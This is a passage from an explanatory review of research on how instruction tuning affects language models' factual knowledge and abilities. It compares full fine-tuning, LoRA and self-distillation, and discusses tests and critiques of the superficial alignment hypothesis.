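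The formula also predicts more forgetting at higher learning rates, which fits the objection to the 2024 experiments. But it can't predict how much a model will forget. The random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, well above zero, and still did almost no harm. The experiment also didn't track whether the wrong answers came from the training data, so it makes the borrowing that Ghosh and colleagues describe more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

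Kaplan and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the first explanation, since tuning with either kind of name introduced the same number of unknown facts. That conclusion holds for forgetting as they measure it. But tuning could also make the model guess more often at questions it can't answer, and their main test cannot detect this because it contains only questions the model could answer before tuning.

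### From isolated facts to Alpaca

The same study tested ways to prevent the loss. One was to train only some of the layers. The models alternate between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Another method was self-distillation. The team trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's.

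| What was trained (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| LoRA on all modules, rank 64 | 95% | 83% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

Attention-only training protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Self-distillation was the only method that let the model learn new facts while protecting old ones. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy at 81%. This may be because, in the mathematical model, a limit on the weights restrains all changes equally, while a limit on the outputs targets the scores where interference appears.

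Kaplan and colleagues then tuned the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where facts are scattered through ordinary instructions and answers. A larger model identified the facts and wrote short questions about them. They also measured how often a judge model preferred the tuned model's answers to Alpaca-style prompts over reference answers, using a benchmark called AlpacaEval:

| Training on Alpaca | Held-out factual accuracy | AlpacaEval preference |
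|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.820 | 38.8% |
| Standard, all weights | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.852 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.860 | 47.2% |

The factual test had only 229 questions, so the fall from 0.820 to 0.795 is a difference of about six answers. The preference scores varied by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation's small lead over standard training may be noise.

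With standard training, factual accuracy rose to 0.869 after three passes and fell only in the last two. Stopping after three would have given the highest factual accuracy of any method. Ghosh and colleagues also used three passes when they tuned all the weights on Alpaca, but they got very low factuality scores. The two experiments differ in the model, the amount of data and the test, and short questions are easier than long answers. Still, the accuracy after three passes is direct evidence that full fine-tuning on Alpaca can leave a model's known facts intact. The early rise probably reflects practice at answering questions more than new knowledge.

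### Whether LoRA prevents the damage

LoRA did little to prevent forgetting in the controlled experiment. With adapters on all modules, held-out accuracy ended at 81% for rank 16 and 83% for rank 64, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues trained the LoRA models until they had learned the new facts, which took longer than with full fine-tuning. By then, the LoRA models had forgotten most of what the fully tuned model forgot. The LoRA runs in the 2024 paper lasted only three passes, at a learning rate that was probably too low. Those models may have kept their facts because training ended before they had learned many new ones.

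LoRA had a larger advantage in *Collaboratively adding new knowledge to an LLM* (Lee and Wynter, 2024), which trained Llama 3 8B on six tasks, including science questions, meeting summaries and Python code. On average, the model learned the new tasks about equally well with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning did more damage to its scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense. After seven successive rounds of training, the overall loss in performance was 7% for full fine-tuning and 1% for LoRA. These tasks mostly teach skills, though, so the result doesn't show what happens when an adapter has to store many new facts.

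Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested that case. They added rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, to only the feed-forward layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and trained them on up to 3,000 facts that the model didn't know. The adapters stored every fact when trained on 500 and 98% of them when trained on 3,000. LoRA can therefore add factual knowledge even at rank 1, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used rank 8. The learning rate, however, was 10⁻³, twenty times the one Ghosh and colleagues used, and training lasted ten passes.

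The adapters also did harm. On a test of about 21,000 questions, the model that had learned 500 facts became less reliable on 19.5% of the questions and more reliable on 9.6%. Training on as few as ten new facts led the model to answer "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times. The model declined to answer about 15% of the questions before training, but almost none after training on ten or more new facts. This tendency to guess, which the forgetting test of Kaplan and colleagues could not detect, supports the earlier warning from Gudibande and colleagues about training a model on facts it lacks.

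Pletenev and colleagues also counted how often models replaced a forgotten fact with an answer from the training data. The share ranged from 0 to 23% and was highest for the models that had learned 500 facts. The 13.9% that Ghosh and colleagues found for LoRA falls within this range, although they counted phrases rather than complete answers. In both studies, most of the LoRA models' errors had some other source.

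The 2024 study does not state where the adapters were placed, and their placement might also explain part of its result. If Ghosh and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, their LoRA models may have been unable to store many new facts, and so had few to interfere with the old ones. This conjecture relies on the attention-only result from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained the attention weights directly instead of through adapters. Their paper is inconsistent about how far that result extends. In its detailed figures for the 1.5B model, training all the attention matrices avoided the forgetting. But for the 7B and 8B models, which are closer in size to those in the 2024 study, the text states that this was not enough and that only training a single type of attention matrix prevented it.

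## Does tuning add abilities? Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis, 2024 to 2026

Ghosh and colleagues report that instruction tuning improves neither a model's factual knowledge nor its skills. With LoRA, tuning changed little of what the base model would have written, and they count this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Full fine-tuning made models less factual, which fits the hypothesis less well, because choosing a format should not have that effect. But the hypothesis is mainly about what tuning can add, and damage from training is weak evidence about that.

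Ghosh and colleagues limited their study to single-turn chat and general-purpose datasets. They did not test RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way of training on preferences between pairs of answers. They accepted that tuning for a particular task, such as step-by-step mathematics, might teach new skills. Most later criticism of the hypothesis concerns cases they excluded.

### Training on responses alone

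Some of the strongest support for the hypothesis came later in 2024. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, deleted the instructions from the LIMA dataset and tuned all the weights of two base models on the responses alone. This can teach a model what a good response looks like, but not which response belongs to which instruction. An automatic judge then compared each model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on the complete pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The team also tried training on a single narrow task:

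| Win rate against ordinary instruction tuning | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt wrote that he had expected the response-only model to produce nonsense. The model trained on mathematics mostly gave a normal recipe when asked for tiramisu.

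A further test suggests why training on responses works. The team checked how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different one. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. The base model can therefore already match responses to instructions, but it gives other kinds of text, such as more questions, a higher probability still. Training on responses makes all of them more likely, and the model's existing ranking then determines which one it produces.

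Hewitt and colleagues also asked how simple the necessary change could be. The high token agreement that Lin and colleagues found doesn't answer this question. Hewitt notes that a strong chess engine might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, and the other 5% could still be hard to find. So the team wrote three rules by hand, which slowly raise the probability of ending the response, change the probabilities of 15 words throughout, and penalize repetition. With these rules and no further training, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons.

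Developers increasingly mix instruction data into pre-training, and these results would be less surprising if they had done so for the models tested. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data, and OLMo's results are similar.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same with newer models and LoRA adapters. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 preferred the model tuned only on responses in 39 to 41% of cases, and human evaluators called most pairs a tie. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model averaged 59.9, the version tuned on complete Alpaca pairs 56.2 and the response-only version 54.1. General-purpose tuning thus made the model a far better assistant without raising its scores on these tests, which agrees with Ghosh and colleagues.

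### Scores that rise with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis looks right mainly because its supporters tested it on chat. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, using up to 10,000 examples of each for most tasks. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

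P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The team saw steady gains over the range they tested, but the curve must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

They then compared two Llama 3 8B models, one tuned on 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers by the LIMA study's method, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. This mismatch between accuracy and GPT-4o's preferences is also a reason for caution about the win rates that Hewitt and colleagues reported.

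GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't acquire all its abilities in pre-training, though they allow that tuning may instead teach it to apply reasoning it already has.

Results from An and colleagues make this second reading more plausible. They gave the untuned Llama 3.1 8B eight worked examples in its prompt, and it solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with the 46.5% that the slightly older Llama 3 8B reached after training on 1,000 problems. Much of the gain from tuning may therefore be ability that a good prompt could also have brought out.

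A separate experiment tested facts. The team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked about the event directly. The other needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. They compared the base model with a version they had first tuned on multi-step questions:

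| Correct answers | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the events | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| After tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Tuning added facts here too. The direct questions were part of the training data, so those scores partly show memorization, but the two-step questions were new. The authors also conclude that reasoning training helps a model learn new facts, but the table supports this less well. On two-step questions, tuning on the events added 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-tuned one, which started with a higher score. The benefit of reasoning training is much clearer when the event is in the prompt, where the gains are 22 and 44 points. Reasoning training seems to have helped the model use a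 fact in the prompt more than store a new one. Both models still made up details of the events.

### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build several open chat models, made a different objection in a 2025 post on his blog Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps for a season while improving the rest of the car. His own group raised the average test score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing little besides the post-training.

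He still calls the hypothesis wrong, because changes this large are far from superficial. Reinforcement learning on math problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on various other reasoning tests. He also thinks the LIMA result misleads readers about data. A few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains often don't carry over to harder tasks.

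Lambert's disagreement with the LIMA team is therefore partly about the word "superficial". In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated), he notes that DeepSeek spent only about 5% of its computing on the reinforcement learning that made R1, but he expects the share to keep growing at leading laboratories. He now thinks that even the idea of drawing out existing abilities may hold only for lighter post-training. The 2024 experiments were light by this standard and involved no reinforcement learning, so his point limits how far their findings extend but does not contradict them.

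The type of training may also fail to show whether tuning adds abilities. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the common division between supervised tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse.

### What the output layer can recover

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the change from tuning is superficial. Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. Its last layer, a single matrix, uses them to score every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues call a gain superficial if changing this matrix alone can produce it, since the layers that process the text stay the same.

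They took Llama 2 base models and trained only the last layer to match the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat. They then compared three versions:

| Correct answers | Base | New output layer only | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and answers here had to be informative as well as true to count. The team calculated that the new layer recovered an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of harmful and toxic responses. It also matched the chat model almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of a response and less well after that.

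In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330 but added them incorrectly to get $894. Llama-2-chat got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues take errors like the $894 total as a sign that the chat model also gained reasoning ability, which a new output layer can't provide.

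Llama-2-chat went through RLHF as well as instruction tuning, so the missing part could come from either one. The definition is also debatable because it treats any change to an earlier layer as deep, even one that only makes the model use an ability it already has.

### Measuring tuning in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition based on how much information it takes to get a given level of performance from a model. The definition doesn't depend on where in the model a change occurs.

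A task, in their terms, is a range of inputs, each with a probability, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English and plan a calculation. The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that can do the task using a model with weights θ, not counting the size of the model. The information the model contains about the task is the difference between this length and the length of the shortest program that works without the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the shortest program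 is long without a model but short with a pre-trained one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team built many and recorded the best score at each length. Some programs contain a prompt with worked examples, some contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering, and some contain the weights of a LoRA adapter. A program's length includes the Python script and its data but not standard software libraries.

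The model compresses any text in the program. A token with a probability of ½ under the model takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

On GSM8K, the three untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of that program may be ordinary code. If it used worked examples, its script took 3,704 bits, which left only 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the compressed examples. That is far too little to explain how to solve word problems, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since an untuned model can fail by not giving its answer in a recognizable form.

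Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. Following precise instructions, such as using only lowercase letters, took more information. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score but 25 million, or about 3 megabytes, to reach its best score on instruction following.

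### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A small program can bring a large gain even if the last few points need much more information. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3 32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. This definition reconciles the two sets of results, but it weakens the hypothesis from the claim that a model learns almost all its abilities in pre-training to the claim that many abilities take little added information to bring out. The new version is also hard to refute, because it sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be.

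Their reply to Chen and colleagues is stronger. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a single matrix can extract it. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than their other programs. An output layer is large, with about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B, many times more than a typical LoRA adapter.

Every measured program length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist, and some of the bounds are probably very loose. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. A much shorter program could instead contain the training data, which the paper puts at about 4 megabytes, and repeat the training.

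The team also compared models before and after their developers' own post-training. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain, which the team describes as a collapse in complexity. But the developers had trained the models on data for both GSM8K and the instruction test, so the team added two other tasks to separate out this effect. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so its later training did more than make the same performance easier to reach. That training included trillions of tokens of additional text as well as post-training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

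Tuning that needs little information to unlock an ability can also change more than style. An improvement from under 30% to 72% on word problems matters to a user, even if the change to the model fits in 545 bytes. The result gives more support to the hypothesis's claim that abilities come from pretraining than to its claim that tuning changes only style.

None of these tasks tests whether a model has learned new facts, and short programs would fail such a test. Suppose 8,000 invented places are each assigned at random to one of 200 countries, and a test asks which country each place is in. The model can't predict the answers, so each one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to store, and a program that gets them all right needs about 61,000 bits. That is fourteen times the length of the mathematics program, and it grows with the number of facts. The study also doesn't measure whether long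 answers are true, which was the main concern of Ghosh and colleagues.

### What a model represents and what it answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and their post-trained versions. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states, and compared their results with the model's own answers. When the task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones, the probes were almost always right for every model. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, but post-training largely fixed that.

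In another task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled examples from news texts to the tuning data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages, but made the models tend to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI chat messages as human.

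Laubrock considers the results on how models represent text largely consistent with the hypothesis. But swapping layers between versions of a model showed that the changes came from early layers for authorship and middle layers for negated statements. A change in how a model uses its representations can therefore begin well before the output layer, contrary to the boundary Chen and colleagues drew. The results also suggest another possible reason for the low factuality scores in the 2024 paper. A tuned model that gives a false answer may still represent the correct one, and grading its answers cannot reveal this.
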